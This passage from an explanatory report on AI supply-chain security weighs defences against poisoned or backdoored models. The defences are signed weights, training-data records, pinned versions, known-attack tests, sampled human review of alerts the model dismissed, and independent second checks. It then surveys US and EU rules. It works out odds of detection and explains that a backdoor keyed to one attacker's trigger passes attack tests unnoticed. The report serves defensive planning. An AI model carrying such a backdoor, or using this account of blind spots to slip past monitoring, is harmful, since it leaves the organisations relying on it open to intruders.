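| Signed weights | In use for some downloadable models | A model file swapped on a download site | Poisoned training; changes to a hosted model |
| Records of training data | Mostly a proposal at the level of single examples | Examples altered after delivery | Examples that were poisoned when written |
| Fixed model versions | Offered by some providers | An unwelcome change to the next version | A backdoor already in the fixed version |
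| Tests with known attacks after each update | Available to any customer | A model that has become generally worse | A backdoor whose trigger is not in the tests |
| Human checks of dismissed alerts | Available to any customer that keeps logs | Repeated wrong dismissals | A single short attack, usually |
| A second check without the same model | Possible now, if vendors disclose their models | Blindness in one model | Attacks that both checks miss |

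A signature on model weights works like one on an ordinary program. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing model files in 2025, and Nvidia signs models it publishes.

Records of training data would matter most in a case like Mercor's. If a supplier signed each delivery as the experts finished it, an AI company could show that nobody had changed an example afterwards. But the records could confirm who supplied a poisoned example without showing that it was poisoned, just as TanStack's attestations accurately described a contaminated process.

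Fixing a model version is like fixing a program version, except that a customer of a hosted model can't check the model's fingerprint. The standing instructions or the gateway may also change while the model stays the same, much as the pipelines fixed to old trivy-action code still fetched a malicious component.

Waiting to adopt a new version is much less useful for models than for public packages, because outsiders can inspect a new package release within minutes but cannot inspect a hosted model in the same way. A customer who waits a month may learn that the new model performs badly, but will probably not learn that it has a backdoor.

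Tests with known attacks are cheap and catch crude failures. If a model has started to miss a share *m* of ordinary attacks, a set of 20 gives this chance of at least one failure:

1 − (1 − *m*)²⁰

The chance of detection is 64 per cent for a model that misses 5 per cent, and 100 per cent for one that misses everything, as the poisoned models in the experiment with Alice's alerts may have done. The test cannot detect a backdoor that responds only to one attacker's trigger, because *m* is then zero.

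Checking dismissed alerts by hand does not depend on guessing the trigger. Suppose a model dismisses 9,900 alerts a day and an analyst reviews 100 of them, chosen at random. An intruder sets off five alerts a day, and the model wrongly dismisses them all. The chance that the analyst sees at least one of them is:

- after one day, 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5 per cent
- after 30 days, 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 78 per cent

The analyst must also recognise the alert as serious. This safeguard would work poorly against ransomware that finishes in an afternoon, but fairly well against spies who stay for months. The logs also let a team recheck past verdicts if the provider later reports a compromise.

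A second check could be a set of fixed rules or a model from another provider. It would produce more false alarms. If a second model flags 2 per cent of the 9,900 dismissed alerts, analysts have 198 more to read each day. Customers could choose an independent check only if vendors disclosed which models their products use.

### What governments require

Most of the guidance in the United States is voluntary. NIST's 2022 *Secure Software Development Framework* advises vendors to protect their code and build systems and to keep records of each release. A 2024 companion for generative AI recommends checking training data for signs of poisoning and tampering before use. For a time, federal suppliers had to sign a CISA form stating that they followed basic secure practices. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew that general requirement and let each agency decide what to ask for.

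The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, binds companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU. Its reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a severe incident, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. Severe incidents include those that could put malicious code into a product, so a breached update channel would qualify. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

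The Act's main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must then choose outside components carefully, keep a list of them and distribute updates securely. Where applicable, security updates must install automatically by default, though users can opt out or postpone them. Manufacturers must also separate security updates from new features where technically feasible, which would make it easier for customers to delay one without delaying the other.

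The Cyber Resilience Act generally covers online services only when they are part of a product the manufacturer sells, so it may not apply to the provider of a hosted model. The EU's AI Act fills some of that gap by requiring providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect the models and the machines they run on. It also requires AI systems in high-risk uses, such as running critical infrastructure, to resist data poisoning. But according to an explanatory passage in the Act, components used only for cybersecurity do not count as safety components of that infrastructure. A model that only sorts security alerts at a power company could therefore fall outside the high-risk rules.
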